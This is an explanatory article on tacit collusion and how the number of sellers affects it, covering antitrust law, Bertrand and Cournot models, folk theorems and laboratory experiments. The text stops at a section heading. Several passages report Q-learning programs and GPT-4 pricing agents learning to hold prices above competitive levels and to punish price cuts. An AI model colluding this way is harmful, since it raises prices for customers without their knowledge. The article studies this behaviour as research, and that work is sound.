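# Tacit Collusion, the Number of Agents and Decentralised Learning

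## What is tacit collusion, and how can learning agents arrive at it?

Tacit collusion occurs when competitors keep prices high, or output or effort low, without communicating or agreeing to do so. They benefit at the expense of others, usually their customers. In explicit collusion, firms first talk to one another and agree on prices, quantities or who serves which customers; such a group is usually called a cartel. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025) quotes the definition of the OECD, an intergovernmental body that publishes guidance on competition policy, which says that tacit colluders maintain the outcome by "recognizing their mutual interdependence". Each firm sees that if it cut its price, the others would cut theirs, so it leaves its price unchanged.

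Tacit collusion drew new attention once sellers began using software to set prices. Bichler and colleagues cite an estimate that, by 2015, algorithms helped set the prices of roughly a third of the top 1,600 products on Amazon. Firms can use software to coordinate prices in an ordinary cartel, as British investigators found online poster sellers had done with simple pricing programs. In tacit collusion by software, by contrast, each firm runs its own program solely to maximise its own profit, and the programs end up setting high prices even though nobody asked for them.

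### Why the law separates the two

*Algorithmic collusion* (Dorner, 2021) describes how United States law treats tacit collusion. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a central antitrust statute, outlaws contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade, which courts have mostly read to mean agreements. A plaintiff therefore usually needs evidence that the firms communicated. According to the judge Richard Posner, the section forbids sellers to agree not to compete but does not require them to compete. In a 1988 appeals judgment, Stephen Breyer gave a practical reason for not extending the law further. He did not think tacit collusion desirable, but he saw almost no way to devise a remedy that a court could enforce, since a judge can hardly order a firm to set its prices without regard to how its competitors will react.

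On that reading, two firms whose programs separately learn not to undercut each other have probably not broken section 1. Dorner notes that the Federal Trade Commission Act, the other key American antitrust statute, has a broader scope. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that it is hard to ascribe any intent to a basic trading program, and that the distinction between explicit and tacit collusion may not hold for agents whose communication looks nothing like human speech.

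### A market with two firms

Economists mostly use two models of competition, and a small market can illustrate both. Two firms sell an identical product that costs each of them 10 a unit to make. At a price of P, customers buy 130 − P units in total.

If the two firms were one, the owner would choose the price P that maximises the profit, (P − 10) × (130 − P). That price is 70. In this joint monopoly outcome, customers buy 60 units and the profit is 3,600, or 1,800 for each firm if they split it evenly.

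In Bertrand competition the firms set prices and customers buy from the cheaper one. At any shared price above 10, each firm can take the whole market by slightly undercutting the other, so the price falls to 10 and neither firm makes a profit. In Cournot competition the firms choose quantities, and the price adjusts to clear the market. A firm whose rival makes q units earns the most by making (120 − q) / 2. Both firms do this only when each makes 40 units, which gives a price of 50 and a profit of 1,600 each.

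Both results are one-shot Nash equilibria, meaning that no firm could gain by changing its choice alone if the market opened only once. Researchers on algorithmic pricing generally use this equilibrium as the competitive benchmark. *Reinforcement Learning and Collusion* (Possnig, 2024), for example, uses it for learning programs in a repeated Cournot game. The benchmark depends heavily on the model. With the same firms and customers, a price of 50 is competitive under Cournot but far above the competitive level under Bertrand.

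Most pricing experiments use a softer form of Bertrand competition in which the products differ a little, so that a dearer seller keeps some of its customers. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, built the market that many later experiments copy. Its sellers already charge a margin of about 47 percent in the competitive benchmark, and about twice that under joint monopoly. To compare results across markets, they use a measure called the profit gain:

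profit gain = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

All three terms are profits per firm. A profit gain of 0 is the competitive benchmark and 1 is the joint monopoly outcome. If the two Cournot firms above each make 35 units, the price is 60, each earns 35 × 50 = 1,750, and the profit gain is (1,750 − 1,600) / (1,800 − 1,600) = 0.75. The price is only halfway between 50 and 70, so customers bear half of the possible price rise even though the profit gain is 0.75. The two measures differ because profit changes little with price near the monopoly price.

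### High price, undercutting, price war, return

If two firms compete only once, they cannot sustain the monopoly price, because either would gain by undercutting the other. Repeated competition can sustain it, because the undercut firm can retaliate in the next round. The table shows the two firms under Bertrand competition. Each charges 70 as long as both charged 70 in the previous round. After any undercutting, both drop to 10, then rise to 40, and then return to 70.

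| Round | A's price | B's price | A's profit | B's profit | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 70 | 1,800 | 1,800 | high price |
| 2 | 69 | 70 | 3,599 | 0 | A breaks the rule and undercuts |
| 3 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | price war |
| 4 | 40 | 40 | 1,350 | 1,350 | partial return |
| 5 | 70 | 70 | 1,800 | 1,800 | high price |

Undercutting earns A an extra 1,799 in round 2, then costs it 1,800 in round 3 and 450 in round 4. Whether undercutting is profitable overall depends on the discount factor, the weight between 0 and 1 that a firm gives to the next round's profit relative to this round's. At 0.95, the later losses discounted to round 2 total 2,116, so A does better to leave its price alone. At 0.5, they total 1,013, so A does better to undercut. The critical discount factor, at which the gain equals the discounted losses, is about 0.83 here.

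B also loses profit in the price war, and Dorner treats this loss as the sign of collusion. If its rival charged 69, a firm that cared only about the current round would charge 68 and take the whole market. Any competitor would respond to a price cut this way, so undercutting is weak evidence of collusion. Lowering the price to cost sacrifices profit, which makes sense only as part of a longer plan to deter the other firm from undercutting. The harshest such plan is the "grim trigger", in which firms respond to a single price cut by pricing at cost for ever.

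### How a program learns to set prices

The programs in most of these experiments use Q-learning, a simple kind of reinforcement learning in which software tries actions and learns to repeat those that earned high rewards. A Q-learning program keeps a table with a row for each state, meaning the situation the program observes, and a column for each action. Each cell holds an estimate of the total discounted profit that will follow from taking that action in that state. In the main experiment of Calvano and colleagues, the state was the pair of prices from the previous round and the action was one of 15 prices, so the table had 225 rows and 3,375 cells.

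A round goes as follows.

1. The program looks up the row for last round's prices.
2. It usually picks the price with the highest cell in that row, and sometimes a price at random.
3. It observes its profit and the new pair of prices.
4. It corrects the one cell that it used, and leaves the rest of the table as it was.

The correction in the last step is

new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit + δ × best value in the new row)

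where δ is the discount factor and α, the learning rate, sets how far one experience moves the estimate. Suppose that firm A in the table above runs such a program, with δ at 0.95 and α at 0.15, and that one cell in it is wrong. Keeping the price at 70 is worth 1,800 a round for ever, which comes to 36,000. The cell for undercutting to 69 stands at 37,000, so the program undercuts. It earns 3,599 and arrives in a row whose best cell, with the price war still ahead, is worth about 33,770. The bracket comes to about 35,680, and the cell drops from 37,000 to about 36,800. After nine such rounds it is below 36,000, and the program stays at 70. Nobody had to write the idea of a price war into it.

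Random choices matter because the program can learn about a price only by charging it. Calvano and colleagues made random choices less frequent over time, setting the chance of a random price in round t to e^(−βt), where β is a small number. At the setting they studied most closely, the program still chose at random two times in three after 100,000 rounds, and less than one time in fifty after a million.

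Each program treats its rival as part of the environment, an approach known as independent learning. The environment therefore changes as the rival learns, and no theorem guarantees that two such programs will converge, though in practice nearly all did. The average profit gain was between 0.7 and 0.9 across the whole range of settings.

A language model arrives at a price by another route. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, gave each of two firms an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4 and let the pair compete for 300 rounds in a market modelled on the one that Calvano and colleagues had used. Before every round each agent received a text with these parts:

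- an instruction in everyday language to maximise the user's profit in the long run
- the cost of a unit, and wording to discourage very high prices
- all prices of the last 100 rounds, with the firm's own sales and profits
- the plans and insights that the model had written down in the previous round

The model returned its reasoning, a new set of notes and a price. GPT-4 retains nothing between calls, so the notes and the price history carried information from one call to the next, as the table of cells does in Q-learning. The model was not trained further. The prompt did not mention retaliation or reveal that the rival was a machine.

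Prices still rose above the competitive benchmark, and the wording of the instruction affected by how much. One version repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability, while another reminded it that undercutting the competitor typically sells more. Under the first, prices were markedly higher and joint profits came close to the monopoly level. The main runs date from the winter of 2023–24, but Fish and colleagues report that the results also hold with GPT-5.2, a much later model. The findings have some practical relevance because, by their account, Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu have begun to use generative AI for pricing.

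### Why high prices do not prove collusion

A price above the benchmark can also come from a mistake. In a 2008 experiment that Calvano and colleagues discuss, Waltman and Kaymak had Q-learning programs choose quantities in a Cournot market. Output was below the competitive level, so prices were higher, and Waltman and Kaymak called this collusion. But output fell even further when the programs were short-sighted and had no memory of past actions. Programs without memory cannot punish rivals for past actions, so these programs had most likely failed to find their best strategy.

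Prices or profits above the competitive level are called seeming collusion when they are not known to result from a strategy of reward and punishment. In *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?*, Abada and Lambin (2023) used this wording for simulated battery operators that bought and sold stored electricity, and suggested that too little exploration by the programs might be enough to produce the result. The cause matters because a firm that discovers its program is missing out on profit will replace it, which may end the high prices. If undercutting would lead to a loss, firms do not have that reason to change.

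To tell the two apart, Calvano and colleagues waited until their programs had settled, forced one of them to undercut for a single round, and then let both run freely. The rival cut its own price in the next round, and in most cases both were back at their old prices within five to seven rounds. The price cut was unprofitable in more than 95 percent of cases, typically lowering the cheater's discounted profit by 3 to 4 percent. The price war was milder than the one in the table above. Prices stayed well above the competitive level throughout, and the programs never used the grim trigger. When the experimenters removed the programs' memory or made them discount future profits heavily, most of the profit gain disappeared. These results are good evidence of a reward-and-punishment strategy, at least for two programs that have trained together in one unchanging market.

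Firms might never get that far in practice, because the programs learn slowly. In the middle of the range of settings, they needed 850,000 rounds on average to settle, which would take sixteen years at one price change every ten minutes, the pace that Bichler and colleagues report for Amazon in 2018. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, also object that the rivals in such experiments all use the same algorithm with the same settings and start at the same moment, which in a real market would suggest that the firms had agreed to do so beforehand. The language-model agents avoid the long delay, since 300 rounds at that pace take about two days.

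There is less evidence on how those agents keep prices high. Fish and colleagues use "algorithmic collusion" broadly, for any above-competitive outcome that learning algorithms produce without human design, so their use of the term does not imply a particular cause. Under the instruction that led to higher prices, a rival's price cut of one dollar was associated with a cut of about ten cents in the following round. This is consistent with mild punishment, but also with the ordinary competitive response that Dorner describes. In a more direct test, they reset runs to an earlier round and replaced the model's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, which raised the next price by about 5 percent of the monopoly margin. What the models write about price wars therefore does affect the prices they set, but this effect explains only part of the gap.

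## Why should more agents make collusion harder?

When more sellers share a market, each receives a smaller part of the collusive profit, but a seller that undercuts the rest can still take all of it. Each seller therefore has more to gain from cutting its price and less to lose. This is the standard reason for expecting collusion to fail as the number of sellers grows, and the critical discount factor measures the size of the effect. In the two-firm example above, that factor was about 0.83 because the price war lasted only two rounds. Economists usually assume a grim trigger, under which the price war never ends. This deters cheating better and shortens the calculation.

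### Price competition

In the same market, a unit costs 10 and customers buy 130 − P units at price P. If n sellers split the market equally at the monopoly price of 70, together they earn 3,600 a round.

A seller that stays at 70 earns 3,600 / n in every round, which with discounting adds up to

(3,600 / n) × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = 3,600 / (n × (1 − δ))

A seller that charges a shade under 70 earns almost 3,600 once and nothing after that. Staying is at least as good if 3,600 / (n × (1 − δ)) ≥ 3,600. The profit cancels, so the size of the market makes no difference, and what remains is

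δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003) derive the same condition in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission. They point out that at a discount factor of about 0.60, two sellers could hold the monopoly price but three would have to price at cost.

Collusion is easiest to sustain when sellers have equal market shares. A seller with a share s of the market stays at 70 only if δ ≥ 1 − s, and the smallest of n sellers cannot have more than 1/n. If the smallest of ten has 2 percent of the market, the threshold is 0.98 instead of 0.90. Every seller has to meet its own threshold, so the least patient one can also break the collusion. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) show this in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, using a model with two sellers of unequal patience. A larger group is more likely to include an impatient seller.

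### Quantity competition

In Cournot competition, a seller that cheats cannot take the whole market, and a price war still leaves every seller some profit. The calculation therefore needs each seller's profit from colluding, from cheating and during a price war.

1. Under collusion, the sellers make 60 units in total and the price is 60 above cost. Each earns C = 3,600 / n.
2. If one seller cheats, the others still make 60(n − 1)/n units between them. Its best reply is half of what they leave of the 120 units that customers would buy at cost, which is 30(n + 1)/n. The price then exceeds cost by the same figure, so the cheat earns D = 900(n + 1)²/n².
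3. In the price war, all return to the competitive benchmark. Each makes 120/(n + 1) units and earns N = 14,400/(n + 1)².

A seller that keeps to the arrangement receives C for ever. A cheat receives D once and N from then on. Keeping to it is at least as good if C/(1 − δ) ≥ D + δN/(1 − δ), which rearranges to

δ ≥ (D − C) / (D − N)

With the three profits filled in, the numerator is 900(n − 1)²/n². The denominator is that same amount multiplied by ((n + 1)² + 4n)/(n + 1)². Dividing one by the other leaves

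δ ≥ (n + 1)² / ((n + 1)² + 4n)

For two sellers the profits are 1,800, 2,025 and 1,600, and the threshold is 225/425, or 0.53.

| Sellers | Critical discount factor, Bertrand | Critical discount factor, Cournot |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.96 |

Both columns rise towards 1, but the Cournot column rises more slowly. With ten sellers, a seller that cheats multiplies its profit by ten under Bertrand competition and by only about three under Cournot.

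Sellers could also punish cheating more harshly than by returning to the competitive benchmark. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Application: Implicit Cartels*, a chapter of course notes on game theory, works through "carrot and stick" strategies for a Cournot market. After any cheating, all firms flood the market and sell at a loss for one round, then return to the collusive quantity. If a firm refuses to join in, the flooding continues. If this punishment wipes out all the profit a cheat could expect from then on, the threshold falls to 1 − C/D. It still rises with the number of sellers, from 0.36 for four to 0.67 for ten in the market above. Under Bertrand, harsher punishment does not help, because pricing at cost for ever already leaves the cheat with no profit.

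### How fast repricing weakens the argument

The discount factor δ applies from one round to the next, where a round is the time sellers need to respond to each other's prices. If money earns interest at a rate R per round, then δ = 1/(1 + R), and Ivaldi and colleagues restate the Bertrand condition as R ≤ 1/(n − 1). Two sellers can therefore collude at interest rates up to 100 percent per round, and three at rates up to 50 percent. Actual interest rates are far lower, and the rate per round is lower still when a round lasts a day.

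At 10 percent a year, the condition works out as follows.

| Sellers reprice every | Discount factor per round | Most sellers that could hold the monopoly price |
|---|---|---|
| year | 0.909 | 11 |
| month | 0.992 | 126 |
| day | 0.99974 | 3,830 |
| ten minutes | 0.999998 | about 551,000 |

Under Cournot with daily decisions, the limit is over 15,000 sellers. The table shows that when sellers can reprice quickly, a small share of the profit cannot by itself explain why large groups fail to collude. It does not show that thousands of shops could tacitly hold a monopoly price. The same holds at the discount factor of 0.95 in the earlier Q-learning example, where up to 20 sellers meet the Bertrand condition. If collusion in such a market faded as the number of sellers rose from two to ten, something other than smaller profit shares would have to be the cause.

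The speed of retaliation matters in practice. Ivaldi and colleagues describe how the United States government bought vaccines in bulk to undo collusion among suppliers. Holding fewer, larger auctions gave each bidder more to gain from undercutting the others and delayed any retaliation.

Sellers may also discount the future for reasons other than interest. Ivaldi and colleagues show that collusion is harder when new competitors are likely to enter, since a cheat loses less from a price war if newcomers would have destroyed the profit anyway. If such events have a 1 percent chance each day of ending the arrangement for good, the effective daily discount factor is 0.99 × 0.99974, or about 0.9897, and the limit falls from 3,830 sellers to 97. That is still far more than the handful of firms that competition authorities usually worry about.

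### What the folk theorem implies for a fixed number of sellers

These thresholds are special cases of a more general result called the folk theorem. If a player responds as well as it can, the others can push its payoff down only to a certain minimum. The theorem states that any set of average payoffs that the players can produce together, and that gives each of them more than their minimum, is the outcome of some equilibrium of the repeated game if the discount factor is close enough to 1. With more than two players, the proof needs an extra technical condition, which mostly ensures that the group can reward and punish players separately.

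*A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games* (2025) traces the idea to Aumann and Shapley and credits Fudenberg and Maskin with the key version for players who discount the future and see every past action. Their equilibria are subgame perfect, meaning that carrying out each punishment would be in the players' own interest when the time came.

For any fixed number of sellers, whether two or 5,000, some discount factor below 1 is high enough to sustain collusion. The number of firms alone can therefore never rule collusion out. The theorem does not predict collusion either. Charging the competitive price in every round is also an equilibrium at any discount factor, and sellers who are patient enough can sustain any profit between the competitive and collusive levels. As Ivaldi and colleagues note, theory lists the possible equilibria of an industry without predicting which one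 will emerge.

With a fixed number of sellers, collusion becomes possible once they are patient enough. But at any fixed level of patience, adding sellers eventually makes collusion unsustainable, because the discount factor it requires rises above theirs under both Bertrand and Cournot competition. A real market has a particular number of sellers and a particular discount factor, so it matters how fast the required patience rises as sellers are added. That rate depends largely on what the sellers can observe.

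### When sellers cannot see who cut the price

So far every seller has known every past price. Ivaldi and colleagues credit Stigler's 1964 article with first stressing that firms often cannot observe their rivals' prices, and Green and Porter's 1984 article with an early formal analysis. They illustrate the problem with Jean Tirole's simplified version, in which two sellers compete on price and each sees only its own price and sales. In any round, demand vanishes with probability μ. A seller with no customers cannot tell whether demand has vanished or its rival has undercut it.

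If the sellers ignored rounds in which either sold nothing, one could undercut the other, which would blame bad luck for its lack of sales. To deter this, they have to start a price war after every such round. These wars reduce their collusive profit even when nobody has cheated, so they do best to make them only as long as deterrence requires. With a permanent price war, the strongest deterrent in this setting, collusion between two sellers requires δ ≥ 1/(2(1 − μ)).

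The same algebra with n sellers gives

δ × (1 − μ) ≥ 1 − 1/n

Because δ is below 1, sellers can collude this way only if μ is smaller than 1/n, however patient they are. If demand vanishes in one round out of twenty, ten sellers need a discount factor of about 0.95, and twenty sellers cannot collude this way. Without the noise, up to 3,830 sellers could collude with daily repricing.

With more than two sellers, it is also harder to tell who has cheated. In a duopoly, a firm that has not cheated knows that any cheating was by its rival. One firm among ten may see that the market price is too low without knowing which of the other nine is responsible. Ivaldi and colleagues therefore distinguish aggregate industry data from figures for individual firms, which trade associations sometimes publish and which make it easier to identify the cheat. They add that even detailed figures are of little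 use if they arrive late.

Collusion is also harder when sellers have unequal information. In a second version of their two-seller model, Keppo and colleagues give one seller poorer market data. That seller cannot reliably detect a price cut, so its threat to punish one is not credible, and both sellers need more patience to collude. Some folk theorems cover players who observe only part of what happens, but according to *A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games*, many of these theorems let players communicate publicly, which tacit colluders by definition do not do.

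### How one seller's influence fades

Sellers may learn little about any one seller from the market price, even if the price is perfectly accurate. Suppose two sellers are each meant to make 30 units and one makes 45. In the market above, the price falls from 70 to 55. Now let the market grow with the number of sellers, so that 100 sellers face fifty times as many customers. If one of them makes 45 units instead of 30, the price falls from 70 to 69.70. Ordinary fluctuations in demand would hide a change that small.

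This argument applies to sellers that are small compared with the market and cannot expand at will. In a Cournot market of fixed size with ten sellers, a seller's best deviation is to raise its output from 6 units to 33, which cuts the price from 70 to 43, a drop the other sellers would almost certainly notice.

*Repeated Games with Many Players* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026) summarises what Green (1980), Fudenberg, Levine and Pesendorfer (1998) and related papers proved. With a fixed discount factor and some noise, as the number of players grows, play approaches what each player would do if only the current round counted. This is because a player who barely affects what the others observe has almost no reason to fear their response.

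Sugaya and Wolitzky illustrate the importance of noise with a group project in which a public alarm goes off if anyone shirks. If nobody ever makes a mistake, this one signal can sustain cooperation in a group of any size, because each player's choice determines whether the alarm goes off. But if each player shirks by accident 1 percent of the time, a given player's choice affects the alarm only when none of the others has slipped. The probability of this is 91 percent in a group of ten, 37 percent in a group of 100 and less than one in 20,000 in a group of 1,000.

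Pai, Roth and Ullman (2014), in *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, reach a similar conclusion using differential privacy, a concept from computer science. A signal is differentially private if a change in one person's behaviour only slightly changes the probability of each possible signal. They argue that signals in large games often have this property naturally, and prove that when they do, play in every round must be close to an equilibrium of the one-round game.

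### Patience, group size and information together

These older results hold patience fixed while the group grows. Sugaya and Wolitzky let patience, group size and information vary together. They assume that each player's action produces an individual outcome with some random noise, which is independent across players. Players see a public signal that depends only on those outcomes. A learning program adds this kind of noise while it explores by sometimes picking a price at random.

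They measure information by channel capacity, C (no longer the collusive profit). This is the largest reduction in uncertainty about all the individual outcomes that seeing the signal can bring about. It cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of different signals that could appear. For N players, they prove that in every Nash equilibrium of the repeated game

average one-round gain from cheating ≤ K × √( (δ / (1 − δ)) × (C / N) )

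where K depends only on the amount of noise and the range of possible payoffs. The left side is what players could gain, on average, by switching to their best action for a single round. Under successful collusion this gain is large, and only the fear of later punishment keeps players from taking it. If the right side is close to zero, no such collusion can exist. The condition for this is that (1 − δ)N/C is large, or in words, that players discount the future heavily compared with the information available per player. Since the bound is on an average, a few players in a large group could still be forgoing large gains.

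They also prove a near converse. If the public learns the outcomes of a random selection of players in each round, as in a tax audit, a folk theorem holds when (1 − δ) × N × log N / C approaches zero. This condition differs from the first only by the factor log N, which grows very slowly, so the first cannot be much improved.

How much group size matters therefore depends on the kind of signal. If sellers see only a market price, C stays bounded however many there are, and 1/(1 − δ) has to grow at least in proportion to N. But if the signal contains separate information about every player, as customer ratings on eBay do, C grows with N and the condition depends little on group size.

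Sugaya and Wolitzky's last theorem concerns collective punishment, such as a general price war, in which everyone's future profits rise and fall together. They show that cooperation sustained this way requires 1/(1 − δ) to grow roughly exponentially with the number of players. The group's best option is to punish everyone when the number of good outcomes falls below some threshold. In a large group, bad luck can push the number below almost any threshold, while one player's conduct rarely changes whether it falls below. If the threshold is low enough that bad luck seldom triggers punishment, one player's cheating is also unlikely to trigger it, so the punishment must be enormous to deter cheating.

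Faster repricing does little to offset a patience requirement that grows exponentially with the number of sellers. Going from daily price changes to one every ten minutes multiplies 1/(1 − δ) by 144, which would make room for about five more sellers if the patience needed grew as e^N. Faster rounds may not help at all, because less happens in each round and the signal becomes noisier. Sugaya and Wolitzky report that Sannikov and Skrzypacz showed in 2007 that this can make collusion through price wars impossible even for two firms. The table's figures of 3,830 and 551,000 sellers therefore depend heavily on the assumption that everyone sees every price exactly.

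These limit results do not give the number of sellers at which a particular market becomes competitive. They also concern equilibrium play, so they do not bound apparent collusion among agents that have not yet learned their best response.

### Finding one arrangement among many

Patient sellers with good information still have to arrive at the same arrangement without discussing it. Arrangements differ in the price, how the sellers divide the market and how they respond to a price cut. With the 15 prices that Calvano and colleagues allowed, two sellers have 225 possible price combinations, four have 50,625 and ten have more than 570 billion. Symmetric sellers might settle on a common price because it is the obvious choice. Sellers with different costs or products have no such focal point, and they may not agree on what breaks the arrangement. Ivaldi and colleagues ask, for example, whether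 a Christmas promotion would count as a breach.

They consider it intuitive that larger groups find this harder, but say there is little economic literature on it. The problem can also be hard to separate from incentives. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* attributes the effect of having more firms in laboratory Cournot markets to changed incentives or less obvious focal points, rather than to the number of firms as such.

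A larger group is also more likely to include a seller who will not collude. If each seller has a 5 percent chance of being one that always charges the competitive price, the chance that a group contains no such seller is 90 percent for two sellers, 60 percent for ten and 8 percent for fifty. *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2020) studies repeated games in which some players always take the same action and the others cannot tell which players these are. Under its assumptions, total industry profit in a Cournot market with linear demand falls to zero as the number of firms increases.

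### Selten's model: four are few and six are many

All the arguments so far suggest that collusion declines gradually as the number of firms grows. Selten (1973), in *A Simple Model of Imperfect Competition*, found a sharp decline in a model where firms can form a cartel with binding quotas, so cheating cannot occur. Each firm first decides whether to take part in the bargaining, without knowing the others' choices. Those that take part can then propose limits on their output, and a limit comes into force only if every firm it covers has proposed the same set of limits. Finally, all firms choose how much to produce, and cartel members must stay within their quotas.

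A firm may earn more by letting the others restrict their output. In the market used above, a cartel of all n firms makes 60 units and each firm earns 3,600 / n. If one firm stays out, the others still do best to make 60 units between them, provided there are enough of them for a cartel to be worthwhile. The outsider then makes 30 units, which lowers the price to 40, and earns 30 × 30 = 900. With three firms, each would earn more by joining, at 1,200. With four, a firm earns 900 either way. With five, joining earns only 720, so a firm that expects all the others to join prefers to stay out.

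The table gives Selten's results, with profits converted to this market.

| Firms | Profit per firm if all join | Profit per firm without a cartel | Probability that a cartel forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,200 | 900 | 100% |
| 4 | 900 | 576 | 100% |
| 5 | 720 | 400 | 22% |
| 6 | 600 | 294 | 1.3% |
| 8 | 450 | 178 | 0.06% |

The probabilities for five or more firms arise because each firm decides at random whether to join. With five firms, each joins with 53 percent probability, and most of the cartels that form include four of the five.

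The sharp drop depends on Selten's requirement that identical firms behave identically. Without it, the model with five firms has other equilibria in which four join for certain and the fifth stays out. Each member earns 450 and the outsider 900, while the symmetric solution gives every firm an expected 438. All five would be better off, but no firm has more reason than the others to accept the lower profit of a member. Selten thought it plausible that firms would fail to agree on who should be the outsider. He also expected the dividing line to depend on the cost and demand functions, so the number five is specific to his linear example.

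Selten's firms form explicit cartels, so the model applies only partly to tacit collusion. Binding quotas prevent members from raising their output when they see that a firm has stayed out. In a repeated market, members could raise their output, and staying out would then start the same price war as cheating. The temptation to leave restraint to others still applies to tacit collusion, and it grows as each seller's share of the joint profit shrinks.

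### Capacity limits and punishment aimed at the cheat

In the Bertrand calculation, the number of sellers matters because any one of them could serve every customer. Suppose instead that the sellers, three or more of them, can make only 90 units in total and that each has an equal part of this capacity. At the monopoly price each sells 60/n units and earns 3,600/n. A cheat can sell no more than 90/n units, so it earns at most 5,400/n. In the price war all sell their full capacity, which brings the price down to 40 and leaves each with 2,700/n. The critical discount factor is

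(5,400 − 3,600) / (5,400 − 2,700) = 0.67

and n has cancelled. Three sellers and three hundred need the same patience. Tight capacity reduces the gain from cheating, but it also softens the price war, since rivals cannot flood the market. The result holds only if additional sellers divide up the existing capacity. If every newcomer could supply the whole market, the threshold would return to 1 − 1/n. Unequal capacities are a different matter, and Ivaldi and colleagues list them among the factors that hinder collusion.

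Large groups can also collude more effectively by punishing only the cheat. In the *Compagnie Maritime Belge* case, cited by Ivaldi and colleagues, shipping companies allegedly chartered "fighting ships" to compete head to head with the vessels of one targeted company. Sugaya and Wolitzky describe a much larger group, the Federation of Quebec Maple Syrup Producers, which organises more than 7,000 producers accounting for over 90 percent of Canadian output. The Federation monitors their sales, and producers who break its rules risk searches, fines, the impounding of their syrup and eventually the loss of their farms. It is an explicit cartel with government approval, so it doesn't show that thousands of sellers could collude tacitly. But it fits Sugaya and Wolitzky's prediction that large groups need accurate monitoring and narrow sanctions. Laboratory experiments can test this prediction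 directly.

Targeting has limits too. Sugaya and Wolitzky note that their folk theorem does not cover Bertrand markets that grow in proportion to the number of sellers, because the gain from undercutting then grows as well. The success of targeting can also depend on whether the group can impose penalties or only withhold rewards. *Bad Apples in Symmetric Repeated Games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2022) considers a large population in which some members never contribute to a public good. Voluntary provision then fails even if the others can direct payments to those who contribute, but it can succeed if they can penalise those who do not. Sellers in an ordinary market can rarely fine each other. They usually punish a cheat by cutting prices, which reduces every seller's profit unless they can offer the lower price only to the cheat's customers.

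## Do groups of people collude less as they grow?

Laboratory experiments mostly find that groups collude less as they grow. Two sellers often keep prices above the competitive level without talking to each other, but four rarely do. In a typical experiment, each student plays one firm at a computer and earns cash in proportion to that firm's profit. The students cannot talk to one another and do not know which of the others are their rivals. The experimenter sets the costs and demand, and so knows the competitive benchmark exactly, which is seldom possible in a real market.

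### From two sellers to five

In *Two are Few and Four are Many*, Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2001) reviewed earlier Cournot experiments and ran new ones with two, three, four and five firms under the same rules. Pairs colluded to some extent. Groups of three tended to produce the one-shot Nash quantity. Groups of four or five never colluded and typically produced the Nash quantity or more. Some came close to the Walrasian outcome, in which firms produce so much that the price falls to cost and they make no profit.

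Groups can therefore produce more or less than the competitive benchmark. In the market used in the earlier sections, four firms would produce 60 units in total under full collusion, 96 in the Nash equilibrium and 120 in the Walrasian outcome. A group that produces more than 96 units has a negative profit gain.

The best-known experiment on price competition is in *Price competition and market concentration* (Dufwenberg and Gneezy, 2000). Each player bid a whole number from 2 to 100. The lowest bidder won that many points, or tied lowest bidders split them, and the others won nothing. In the only Nash equilibrium, everyone bids 2. Twelve students took part in each session, and the experimenters randomly assigned them to new groups of two, three or four in each of ten rounds. The table gives the average winning bid in the two sessions for each group size.

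| Group size | Round 1 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29.7 and 23.0 | 37.8 and 36.0 |
| 3 | 21.5 and 16.5 | 5.3 and 3.2 |
| 4 | 24.0 and 6.3 | 2.0 and 2.4 |

All groups started by bidding well above 2. Groups of three and four then learned to compete, but pairs did not. Because rivals changed from round to round, a player who lost to a low bid could hardly take revenge on the person who had made it, so the pairs' high bids are best treated as seeming collusion. Dufwenberg and Gneezy also drew pairs from a pool of 24 students to make repeat meetings even rarer. The winning bids in the last round were lower, at 20.5 and 24.3, but still far above 2.

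They suggest that occasional stray bids explain the difference. Suppose each rival usually bids 2 but bids 100 in one round out of twenty. Against one such rival, a bid of 99 earns 4.95 points on average and a bid of 2 earns 1.05. Against two, a bid of 99 wins only if both rivals bid 100 in the same round, so it earns 0.25 on average, while a bid of 2 earns 0.70. Against three, a bid of 99 earns almost nothing. With these numbers, even someone who cares only about the current round earns more by bidding high in a pair, but not in any larger group.

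Individual students had little lasting influence on how others bid. In one session with groups of four, six of the twelve students bid 100 in round 5, and the average winning bid climbed to 28 in round 6. It then fell every round until it reached 2.4. In one session with pairs, a student bid 2 in all ten rounds, but the others kept bidding close to 50 on average.

*Counterintuitive number effects in experimental oligopolies* (Orzen, 2007) compared sellers who faced new rivals each round with sellers who faced the same ones, in a market where one-shot theory predicts that prices rise with the number of sellers. This can happen if some customers buy without comparing prices. With more rivals, a seller is less likely to win the customers who do compare, so it has more reason to charge the rest a high price. When rivals changed every round, prices followed this prediction. When the same people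 met repeatedly, pairs charged substantially more, but groups of four charged about the same as before. This difference is better evidence of tacit collusion than a high price alone. With fixed rivals, prices no longer rose with the number of sellers, and towards the end pairs charged more than groups of four.

### Whether three sellers differ from four

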